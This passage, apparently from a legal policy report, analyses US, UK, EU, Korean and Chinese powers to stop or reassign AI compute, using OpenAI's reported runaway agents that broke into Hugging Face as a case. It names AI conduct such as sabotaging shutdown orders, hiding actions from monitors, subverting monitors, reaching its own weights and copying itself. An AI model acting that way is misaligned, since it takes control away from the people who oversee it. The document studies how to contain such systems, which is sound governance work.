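Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a license. The letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally needs. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A letter covering every foreigner was new. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, said that these letters don't necessarily go through the same interagency process as a license, S&P Global reported.

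The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation covers exports that might end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown, a law firm, thinks the models' reported hacking ability provides some factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using the military intelligence regulation to restrict people from every country.

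Export controls may not cover remote use of a model such as Fable 5, because users receive answers but not the model itself. The Commerce Department told companies in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no underlying technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June.

Model weights would fit the law much better, because someone can hand them over. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein notes that these employees could include some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

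Two arguments could rescue the government's position. The first concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, giving a rival access to the model looks more like exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers this argument by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can, with great effort, reconstruct something like a finished program's source code, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished programs.

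Rozenshtein raises the other possibility, that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack tool, might qualify as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. That could justify controlling dangerous answers, but the letter controlled the models themselves, and most of what people ask a model has nothing to do with weapons.

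The critics probably have the better reading of the text. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought Commerce didn't already have that power. But Rozenshtein called the authority "plausible" three days after the letter, and no court has settled the point. Congress exempted the 2018 act from the usual procedure for challenging agency decisions, so a company has to argue that Commerce went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech sued on the first of these grounds, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

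Commerce has since found a stronger legal basis for regulating access to computing capacity. A rule in force since November 19 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing capacity to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because the rule controls the hardware, Commerce doesn't have to show that each use of it is an export. The rule also removed the Biden administration's unenforced control on model weights, according to Timewell (2026).

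Even if the June order was entirely lawful, a similar one would have been nearly useless against OpenAI's runaway agents in July, which were running in an internal test with no customers. An export order could have barred OpenAI's foreign staff from accessing the model, including some of the people trying to contain it, but the agents would have kept running. Export controls can close a public service because its owner can't tell foreigners from Americans, but they don't give anyone the power to order an American company to stop running a model for its own use.

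Two hypothetical cases can test the older powers. In the first, a dangerous agent is running on a known cluster in Virginia. The American firm behind it refuses to stop it, and the data center operator won't act without an order. In the second, the same cluster is working normally, but a public health agency needs half its chips by tomorrow.

### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606) is often called the president's internet kill switch. It gives the president separate powers over radio and wire communications.

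The president can close a radio station after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or some other national emergency. The president can close a wire communication facility only after proclaiming war or a threat of war involving the United States. In both cases the president can also have the equipment removed, or let a government department use the facility and compensate the owner.

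A data center's fiber connections are clearly wire communication, since the act's definition includes the equipment and services that go with transmitting messages. A rack of AI chips is much harder to describe that way. The radio power has a much broader trigger, but it does not cover AI chips. Apart from radio stations, it allows the president to close only devices that could serve as navigational aids more than five miles away, which AI chips could not do even though they emit faint radio waves.

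The president could therefore use section 706 to cut the network connections of the building in Virginia that houses the agent, but would have to proclaim a threat of war over an American company's software. Isolating the agent might well be enough, though it would also cut off every other tenant. Signing the proclamation could take an hour, but reaching every carrier that serves the building would take longer.

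Section 706 would do little for the health agency. It lets the president give essential messages priority on telephone and data networks during a war, but the agency needs chips.

Franklin Roosevelt used the radio power three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. No president has used section 706 to close a data center or any part of the internet. The section does not require a hearing before a closure, although an owner can sue for more compensation if the government takes over a facility. A court could review whether the president had gone beyond the statute, but judges have rarely been willing to second-guess a president about a threat of war.

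### Sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of most US sanctions. The president can use it only after declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president, usually acting through the Treasury Department, can then block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

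Sanctions work well against a foreign customer. If Treasury puts a foreign company on its sanctions list, American cloud providers have to stop serving it and end any jobs it is running. Presidents have renewed an emergency over foreign cyberattacks every year since 2015, so a new listing wouldn't need a new declaration. Treasury can list a company without warning it, and could plausibly do so within a day if the evidence was ready.

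IEEPA is a poor fit for the agent in Virginia. The agent's owner and the threat are both American, unless the firm has a foreign partner or the agent is working through servers abroad. IEEPA also doesn't help the health agency, because freezing a cluster keeps people from using it but doesn't give the agency access. The president can confiscate foreign property only when the United States is fighting a war or a foreign country has attacked it.

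The government has used IEEPA to restrict computing services. The Harvard Law Review notes that sanctions on Russia cover certain cloud-based services. In 2024 Commerce used rules based on IEEPA to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, though it gave existing customers about three months to switch.

Since 1988 Congress has barred presidents from using IEEPA to regulate "informational materials" such as books, films and news. In 2020 a federal judge relied partly on this exception to stop the first Trump administration from removing TikTok from app stores. An AI model's answers are arguably informational materials too, a point Legion LegalTech raised in its lawsuit against the June order. Harvard Law Review concludes that IEEPA would have been an even weaker basis for the order than export controls.

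### What the Defense Production Act can reassign

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 in response to the Korean War. Title I gives the president two powers that suit a shortage of computing capacity. Under the priorities power, the government can require a company to accept an order and fill it before other customers' orders. The allocations power lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities directly. Both powers must be used to promote the national defense, which Congress has defined to include disaster preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, so the health agency has a reasonable chance of qualifying. Presidents have delegated these powers to several departments, and Commerce covers most industrial goods and services.

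Suppose the cluster in Virginia has 10,000 chips and the provider has rented out all of them. Commerce could approve a priority order for 5,000. The provider would have to move or suspend enough ordinary customers to fill the order, and would be paid its normal price. The act protects the provider from damages if filling the order makes it break other contracts. In an emergency, the order can require the provider to accept or reject it within six hours, or twelve if the disaster hasn't happened yet. That is extremely fast for government procurement, though the deadline applies to accepting the order, not to delivering working machines.

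The act is a procurement law and wasn't designed to stop anything. Officials could perhaps use it against the agent in Virginia by placing a priority order for the entire cluster and then leaving it idle. The agent would lose its chips because the government had rented them. The firm's lawyers would certainly object, and could argue that the government was buying a service it didn't intend to use. The order would also have to go to whoever controlled the chips. In a colocation data center, that might be the firm itself, which had already refused to cooperate.

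Priority orders are routine in defense contracting, and some presumably cover computing, but there is no well-known case of one forcing a cloud provider to displace commercial customers at short notice. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act's allocations power to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country, which shows that the power can work quickly for ordinary goods. In 2023 the Biden administration used a different part of the act to make AI developers report on large training runs, a much smaller demand than giving up chips. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

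Courts can decide whether an order goes beyond what the act allows, but a company that ignores an order while waiting for a ruling risks criminal penalties. Most of the act also expires unless Congress keeps renewing it, so anyone planning to use it in an emergency needs to check that the relevant powers are still in force.

### Injunctions and seizure warrants

Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route. A court can issue an order naming a specific company and machine without a declared emergency or a foreign threat, but someone must first show that a law has been broken or is about to be.

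The fastest civil order is a temporary restraining order. A federal judge can issue one within hours, without hearing the other side, if a sworn statement shows that immediate and irreparable harm would otherwise follow. It normally lasts up to 14 days. A preliminary injunction can last longer, but it requires notice to the other side, and the judge weighs the strength of the case, the harm to each party and the public interest.

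Private companies can also seek these orders. Since 2010 Microsoft has repeatedly sued the unidentified operators of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and obtained orders to cut off the internet addresses used to control the botnets. In principle, Hugging Face could have asked a judge in July to order the cloud platform Modal to close the application that the attackers were using as a base, even without knowing who owned the agents. This would have removed one route into Hugging Face's systems, but it wouldn't have stopped the agents at OpenAI.

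The best precedent for stopping software is probably the Coreflood botnet case of 2011. The Justice Department persuaded a federal judge to let it replace the botnet's control servers with its own and send infected computers a command to stop running the malicious program. It also seized five servers and 29 internet domains. A similar court order would be just as valid against a capable AI agent but could be much less effective, because the agent, unlike Coreflood, might argue or adapt.

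A restraining order binds the people a judge names and anyone who knows about it and is actively helping them. Government lawyers would therefore want to name the data center operator in the first filing, in case the firm ignored the judge. If the operator had done nothing wrong, the lawyers could use the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts order third parties to give reasonable help in carrying out court orders. Switching off a rack of machines is a much smaller request than the FBI made in 2016, when it obtained an order for Apple to write software to unlock a terrorist's phone. Apple fought the order for about six weeks, until the FBI found another way in and dropped the case.

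Agents can take the machines with a seizure warrant, which a judge can approve by telephone if there is probable cause that the machines contain evidence of a crime or were used to commit one. Since 2016, judges have also been able to issue warrants for some remote searches across many districts. The FBI used one in 2021 to delete hackers' backdoors from hundreds of privately owned servers.

The word "crime" is hard to apply to a runaway AI, because federal hacking law generally requires a person who acted knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI meant its agents to break into Hugging Face. The firm in Virginia would be easier to accuse once officials had explained the problem and it had refused to stop. Before then, a judge could reasonably ask who the suspect was. The June executive order on AI doesn't solve this because, as Perez notes, the order's one firm power of this kind directs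 prosecutors toward people who use AI to break into or damage computers illegally.

Seizing machines can also hurt people who have nothing to do with the case. When the Justice Department shut down the file-sharing company Megaupload in 2012, ordinary customers lost access to their files along with the alleged pirates. Seizing a cluster would cut off its other customers in the same way. A warrant is also a poor way to help the health agency, since the government takes the machines as evidence and can't simply put them to work.

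### Should officials stretch old laws this far?

The best argument for stretching existing powers is that Congress hasn't provided anything better and the danger is too urgent to wait for new legislation. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, strongly criticizes the administration's handling of AI. But in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, it concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. It wants Congress to give presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

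Anthropic took a similar position, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June order the worst kind of licensing, because it came after release and followed no agreed test. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that a statute would at least set a clear standard that companies could cite and courts could enforce. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the resulting suspicion about motives made matters worse.

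Recent Supreme Court decisions favor the critics, and would make it harder for the government to use a 1934 communications law against a data center than it would have been a decade ago. Since 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The court also expects clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. In February 2026 it ruled that IEEPA doesn't allow the president to impose tariffs, even though the act lets the president "regulate" imports.

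But an order with a weak legal basis can still be effective. An essay in Just Security, written before the June order, predicted that courts would immediately frustrate any AI permit scheme without plausible backing in statute. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, at officials' request, to partners whose names it had shared with the government. Because OpenAI complied, no court had to rule on the request. The company launched the model more widely in July, after the administration approved. By October the government still hadn't published its framework for such releases, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) observed that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

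This makes borrowed powers look more useful for emergencies than they probably are. Companies that sell to the public, need government goodwill and could face criminal penalties tend to comply first and argue later. An obscure firm that believes its agent is harmless, or is making a lot of money from it, may go to court, and even a two-day delay would give the agent more time to copy itself.

Better laws would solve only part of the problem. Perez had two AI models classify 1,213 incidents in which AI caused harm, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where somebody could have, the means they lacked were mostly legal or institutional for harms such as false information or financial loss, and mostly technical for AI agents and physical harms. The exact percentage is unreliable because it depends on the models' judgments about what might have happened. The difference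 between the categories makes sense, though, because legal authority to shut down a machine doesn't help if nobody knows how to find it.

The table applies each power to the cluster in Virginia.

| Power | Trigger and decision-maker | Could it stop or reassign the cluster? | Whom it reaches | Speed | Review | Use on computing services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | National security risk from an export; Commerce | Neither directly; it can force a public service offline | Developers, and cloud providers if access counts as an export | Hours | Narrow; mainly whether Commerce exceeded its powers | Yes, against Anthropic in June 2026 |
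| Section 706 | Proclaimed state or threat of war, for wires; president | Could cut its network links; weak basis for seizing chips | Network carriers, and perhaps data centers | Hours to sign, longer to carry out | No prior hearing; later claims for compensation | Never on a data center |
| IEEPA | Declared emergency over a foreign threat; president, usually through Treasury | Could stop a foreign user; can't reassign chips | Developers and cloud providers | About a day if an emergency already exists | Courts; Congress can end the emergency | Yes, including cloud services for Russia |
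| Defense Production Act | Need tied to national defense; president or a department | Could reassign capacity; stopping an agent this way would be a stretch | Developers, cloud providers and data center operators | Six or twelve hours to accept an emergency order, plus delivery | Courts, on whether the order exceeds the act | Reporting rules for AI; no well-known takeover of cloud capacity |
| Court injunction | Evidence of a legal violation and urgent harm; judge | Could stop it; can't normally reassign it | Anyone the judge names, including cloud providers | Hours to days | A hearing soon afterward, then appeal | Yes, against botnets |
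| Seizure warrant | Probable cause of a crime; judge | Could stop it by taking the machines; can't reassign them | Whoever holds the machines | Hours to days | A judge beforehand; owners can ask for their property back | Yes, against servers and botnets |

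## Laws and bills that let governments order an AI shutdown

Legislators in the United States and Britain have drafted powers specifically to stop an AI system, so that officials wouldn't have to rely on export or wartime law. Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. South Korea, the European Union and China have laws in force that regulators could use to stop some AI products, though none was written to deal with a runaway agent. Each of these measures requires a named company to act, in most cases the developer or whoever offers the model to the public. Naming that company works well when it also runs the model, as OpenAI did in July, but poorly when somebody else has a copy.

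### Who would have to obey the AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. Congress record of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on July 23, a week after Hugging Face announced the break-in. But the draft on Ted Lieu's website, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated July 13, three days before the announcement. Its drafters so had hypothetical dangers in mind, and parts of the text fit the July incident badly.

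The bill would give the job to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. It would apply only to a company that operates a covered AI system or a product containing one, offers that system to others (for example, as a hosted service), and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or noncommercial use don't count.

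An AI system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the going US price for cloud computing. At $3 per chip per hour, for example, $100 million buys about 33 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running for ten weeks.

If CISA applies the current cloud price under this test, a model that cost $150 million to train would no longer be covered once prices had fallen by more than a third, even though it would be just as dangerous and cheaper to run. CISA could correct this, since the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

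The bill would cover a cloud provider that sells access to a covered model as a service and earns enough from it, as the largest providers plausibly do. It doesn't regulate data centers as such, and it would not cover colocation operators, network carriers, utilities, or providers that only rent out chips on which customers run their own software. The bill therefore concerns the top half of the six-step ladder, where the developer cooperates or at least can act.

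### Four kinds of covered incident

CISA could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, in consultation with the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
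- concealment, by the system, of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The examples of loss of control include an AI system disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitor, and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

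Only unintended conduct has to cause a minimum amount of damage. Setting no minimum for other conduct makes sense if the aim is to act early, since the best moment to stop an agent has probably passed by the time it has done $100 million of damage. But concealment counts however minor it is. A coding agent that hid a failed check from the software reviewing its work would arguably qualify, and a determined official could probably find something similar at any large developer. The main restraint on the official is a requirement that the ordered action be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

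The bill excludes any of the four that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Developers provoke bad behavior to study it, and they would look less hard if finding it could get their product shut down. But OpenAI's agents were in a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face. Government lawyers could point out that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that "other structured testing" has no such condition, and could also argue that the bill doesn't cover a research model that OpenAI had never offered to anyone.

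An order can also be issued only after an incident "has occurred". Strong evidence that one is about to happen isn't enough, although the graded measures that CISA has to consider for its rules would apply at that earlier stage.

### What an order would require

Within 90 days of enactment, CISA would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use that the company or the government considers risky, and shut the system down. The list doesn't include stopping a training run, which OpenAI also had to do in July. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, much longer than the 24 hours California allows when there is imminent danger.

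CISA would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of responses, matched to how severe and immediate the risk is. A company might throttle a model, limit who can use it, or change its compute allocation. It might disable a single capability, such as writing code that attacks other computers, or suspend the whole system. It might also move an operation that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version, which would matter most to a hospital. CISA would have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure too. But it would only have to consider these measures and risks, so the final rule could leave any of them out.

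The bill's mention of compute allocation is narrow. A company might have to cut a suspect model from 10,000 chips to 1,000, but officials couldn't give the other 9,000 to a public health agency. The bill deals with containment emergencies, so anyone who needs chips urgently would still have to use the Defense Production Act.

The timing is also a problem, because CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down an AI system, and the standards could come three months after the rule requiring companies to be able to do it.

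A company that receives an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell its users as far as practicable, and confirm to the government that it has complied. CISA would then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site, and report to Congress. Preserving the weights lets investigators find out what went wrong and prevents a mistaken order from destroying a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make. But it also keeps a dangerous model in existence, and the bill sets no rules for storing it.

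The company could ask CISA to reconsider within 48 hours of the order, but would have to obey in the meantime. CISA would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill doesn't suspend the order while the court considers the case, though judges can usually pause a government order if the company seems likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm.

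Requiring companies to obey a shutdown order before they challenge it is right for a containment emergency. If a petition suspended the order, the owner of a runaway agent could give it another week to run by filing one. The bill's weakness is that it sets no expiry date for the order and no test for lifting it. Anthropic spent 18 days in June negotiating over when an order should be lifted.

### Would the fines work?

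A company could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions and up to $2 million a day for violating the rest of the section, in both cases after notice and a chance for a hearing.

A company with $500 million in revenue, just enough to fall under the bill, would owe a year's revenue after 25 days of fines at the higher rate. A company with $50 billion in revenue earns about $137 million a day, so if obeying the order meant losing most of that, paying the fine would be much cheaper. The company would probably face more than the fine, because the attorney general could sue, and a company that ignored a judge's order would be in contempt of court. But a lawsuit takes time, and speed matters most with the largest developers.

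The bill also forgives a violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown mechanism had been broken for four weeks could therefore still be in compliance.

If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Britain's amendment NC12

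In Britain, New Clause 12 (NC12) was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security duties of companies that provide essential services. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) proposed letting the secretary of state direct the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems that they deploy. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, and ten others from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, along with one independent, put their names to it. The campaign group ControlAI worked with Sobel on the proposal, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

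NC12 provided that regulations "may" confer the power. A minister would have had to write those regulations before anyone could use it, and a government that disliked the idea could have done nothing.

For a situation to meet the definition of an emergency, the minister must have reasonable grounds to believe three things. First, the security or operation of a relevant computer system has been compromised. Second, an AI system caused or contributed to the compromise, whether or not it was acting autonomously. Third, the compromise poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

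The British test is much harder to meet than the American one. An AI system that hid its actions from a monitor could trigger an order under Lieu's bill, but in Britain it would also have to be connected to a compromised system and a possible catastrophe. The British test is broader in another way, because it plainly covers people who deliberately use AI to attack a power grid.

NC12 would also require operators of data centers that train or run AI to prepare for a shutdown. They would need the equipment to carry one out and a secure channel for receiving the minister's instructions. They would also have to hold regular exercises and complete a review before reopening. The secure channel would help operators confirm that an order is real. Without it, an operator might reasonably refuse to act on an urgent phone call from a stranger claiming to be the government.

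Within seven days of a direction, the minister would have to give Parliament a report with reasons and try to arrange a debate in each house. A separate report every six months would cover possible causes of AI emergencies, including systems "described as 'superintelligent AI'". ControlAI suggested that this could be the first legal definition of superintelligence. It would have little effect, because it appears only in the list of subjects for the six-monthly reports and none of the powers depends on it.

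Failing to meet the requirements would be a criminal offense. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was committing or about to commit such an offense, officials could themselves close the premises or turn off the systems. The operator could then apply to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements and order compensation.

Oddly, that remedy applies when officials step in over a suspected offense, but not to the original direction to shut down. An operator who resisted might therefore get a hearing and compensation, while one who obeyed at once would have no stated right to compensation. The obedient operator could still challenge the minister's decision through ordinary judicial review, but the clause would work better if it rewarded cooperation.

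### The House of Lords version

The House of Commons debated the bill on June 16 and voted on three amendments, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill then went to the House of Lords without NC12. By August 14, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had proposed a revised version, which appears in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

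The most important change is that the Lords version covers any AI system "operating from data centres". NC12 covered a system only if a substantial number of people in Britain, or providers of essential services, could use it. It would have excluded an agent that a company ran only for its own purposes, even if that agent was attacking hospitals.

Clement-Jones also extended the duties to "AI providers", meaning those who deploy AI systems on a substantial scale, and added prison terms of up to two years. Adding the prison terms shifted the numbering, but nobody updated the cross-references, so the duty to tell operators about their right to go to the High Court refers to the prison terms instead of the power to close premises. Parliamentary drafters would easily fix this, but the error suggests that the text had received little scrutiny.

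Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud provider Civo, supported it but argued that Britain's dependence on foreign technology gives other governments and companies a kill switch of their own. Boost has a commercial interest in this argument, since Civo sells an alternative to foreign providers. Still, foreign customers had lost two of Anthropic's models overnight in June, and 74% of respondents to a survey by the Swiss company Proton were worried about losing access to services. The Commons had already voted 255 to 77 against a clause requiring the government to publish a strategy on this kind of dependence.

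### The British government's position

On September 11 the Cabinet Office rejected the kill switch, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*. A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking access to models in Britain wouldn't prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly argued that cutting off access to a model would do little for the British if the United States went on to build superintelligence.

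This is a good reason not to rely on a British kill switch, but a weak argument against having one. The objection holds for a model running in Virginia, or one that anybody can download, but the amendment is mainly about machines in Britain. If an agent on a cluster outside London were attacking hospitals, switching off the cluster would stop that copy, which would help the hospitals even if other models existed abroad.

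The government could have made a better argument from Part 4 of its own bill, which lets the secretary of state give directions to regulated companies for national security purposes. The bill brings data centers into regulation, so a minister could plausibly direct an operator to disconnect one dangerous customer. That would be faster to defend and more precise than closing a building. If that reading is right, Britain would mostly lose the preparation by rejecting the amendment, including the equipment, secure channels and exercises.

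Three days before the Cabinet Office rejected the kill switch, the government declined to support a separate bill from Sobel to ban the development of superintelligent AI, though it left room for narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Since September the government has moved toward learning about incidents more than stopping them. On October 12 Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that officials were developing plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Narayan was also considering how companies could report near misses, which would have been relevant to OpenAI's ignored warnings in May and June.

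A week later the government proposed an amendment of its own to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that later regulations will set out the details, after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Britain would struggle to enforce these powers against a company with no staff or property in the country, though the biggest American developers have offices in London.

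The bill is close to finished. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on November 24, and the Lords will consider the Commons' response on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Companies would have to send a first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to pass the bill, but the summary in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) mentions no power to shut down AI. Burnham also called that day for an international agreement under which people can tell when AI is going wrong "and step in". Ministers will also need some way to step in at home if the company involved won't cooperate.

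### Powers already in force in South Korea, the EU and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Its nearest equivalent to an emergency shutdown is an order from the minister of science and ICT to stop or correct a violation. As enacted, the act lets the minister investigate a company that may have broken its rules and issue the order after finding a violation. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and be ready to respond to safety incidents.

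The minister can therefore issue an order only if a developer has broken a rule. If a developer met all the act's requirements and still lost control of its model, the minister might have no grounds to act. The fine for ignoring an order is at most 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, about a thousandth of the daily fine that Lieu's bill would impose. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

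The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, and since August 2, 2026 it has been able to enforce them with fines. It can require a developer to comply with the act or to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has found. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The fine for ignoring such a demand can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, as much as the highest American daily fine would total in 75 days.

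The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, training a model with a trillion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is nine times the European threshold and just under the South Korean one.

These European powers are better suited to a dispute lasting months than to an emergency. The Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before demanding anything, and evaluating a model takes time. Withdrawing a model from the market wouldn't necessarily stop its developer from running it in its own laboratory, where the July incident started.

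China has no well-known law specifically for shutting down an AI system that has escaped control, but its general powers are broader than any of these. Under the Cybersecurity Law, provincial and national authorities that find a serious security risk can summon the head of a "network operator" and require the operator to fix the problem. The term includes network owners, network managers and companies that provide services over networks, so it should cover both cloud providers and data centers. With the State Council's approval, the authorities can also restrict communications across a region during a major security emergency. Separate rules from 2023 let regulators suspend a generative AI service that breaks those rules.

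Chinese officials have shown that they can cut off a region's internet access. After riots in 2009, before the Cybersecurity Law existed, they disconnected most of Xinjiang from the internet for about ten months.

### One rented cluster under six sets of rules

Suppose a company with 200 employees has licensed a model's weights, fine-tuned them (trained the model a little further for its own purposes) and built an agent that only its staff use. The agent runs on chips rented from a cloud provider. It has started breaking into hospitals' computer systems, but the company sees nothing wrong in its logs and refuses to stop it. The model's original developer has no access to this copy. The table assumes the chips are in the country whose law applies.

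| Law or proposal | Whom officials could order to act | Could they stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | At most the original developer | No |
| NC12 (UK, not adopted) | Probably nobody, since only the company's staff use the agent | No |
| Lords version (UK proposal) | The data center operator | Yes, by shutting down the data center |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | The company, if it counts as an AI business and has broken the act | Yes, if it obeys |
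| AI Act (EU) | The original developer, through the Commission; perhaps the company, through a national regulator | The developer couldn't; the company could |
| Cybersecurity Law (China) | The cloud provider, the data center operator or the company | Yes |

The American result is the most awkward, because the bill would cover only the developer, which can't shut the agent down. It would not cover the company, which is too small and doesn't offer its agent to anyone, or the cloud provider, which only rents out chips. CISA could widen the definition of a covered company in its yearly update, though it would have to consider the burden on small businesses. It might instead press developers to build a remote off switch into every copy they license. The switch would work on careless customers, but anyone with the weights and enough skill could probably remove it.

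In Europe, a company that fine-tunes a model takes on the original developer's duties only if the change is large enough. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. For the model with a trillion weights, that is 3 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than a company of 200 people is likely to use. A national regulator might still order the company to fix or disable its agent as a dangerous AI system, but that order would go to a company that has already refused to act.

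The Lords version would let the minister direct a shutdown order to someone able to carry it out. However, it allows the minister to shut down a single AI system only if the system is deployed on a substantial scale, and one company's agent on a few racks is not. To stop that agent, the minister would have to close the data center, including everything else running there, or rely on the national security directions in Part 4.

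A better law would let officials order whoever controls the machines to suspend one customer's account or switch off particular racks. Cloud providers could reasonably object, because they usually can't see what a customer's software is doing. They would have to trust the government to identify the right account, and an error could take an innocent business offline. Immunity for following an order in good faith would protect providers from lawsuits but wouldn't prevent such errors. A few extra lines in Lieu's bill could add the power to issue these orders. Without them, American officials facing this case would still have to ask a judge for a restraining order against the cloud provider.

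## Finding and stopping an AI system through developers and cloud providers

A court order against a cloud provider is useful only if someone can identify the machines to stop. In July, Hugging Face could see the attack but not where the agents were running. Once responders know where a system is running, developers and cloud providers can carry out most of the shutdown with controls they already use against fraud and unpaid bills.

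### From an attack to a machine

Responders usually start with the network address that an attack came from and the exact time. Public registers show which company controls the address. If it's a cloud provider, its records should show which customer was using the address at that moment, which machines that customer had rented, and which building they were in. The time matters because hundreds of customers can share one outgoing address, and a rented machine may keep its own address for only a few minutes.

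The address may lead only to a relay. Responders then have to find out who was connecting to the relay and start again, perhaps with another provider in a different country. In July, for example, a search that began with Hugging Face's logs could have led only to the Modal customer whose open application one of the agents had taken over.

An agent's directing program and its model often run in different places. If the developer hosts the model, every request includes a key tied to an account. The developer can compare the times of the attack with its request logs to identify the key, then disable it without finding the directing program. This is probably the fastest search available, but it doesn't work if the agent runs on someone's own copy of the weights.

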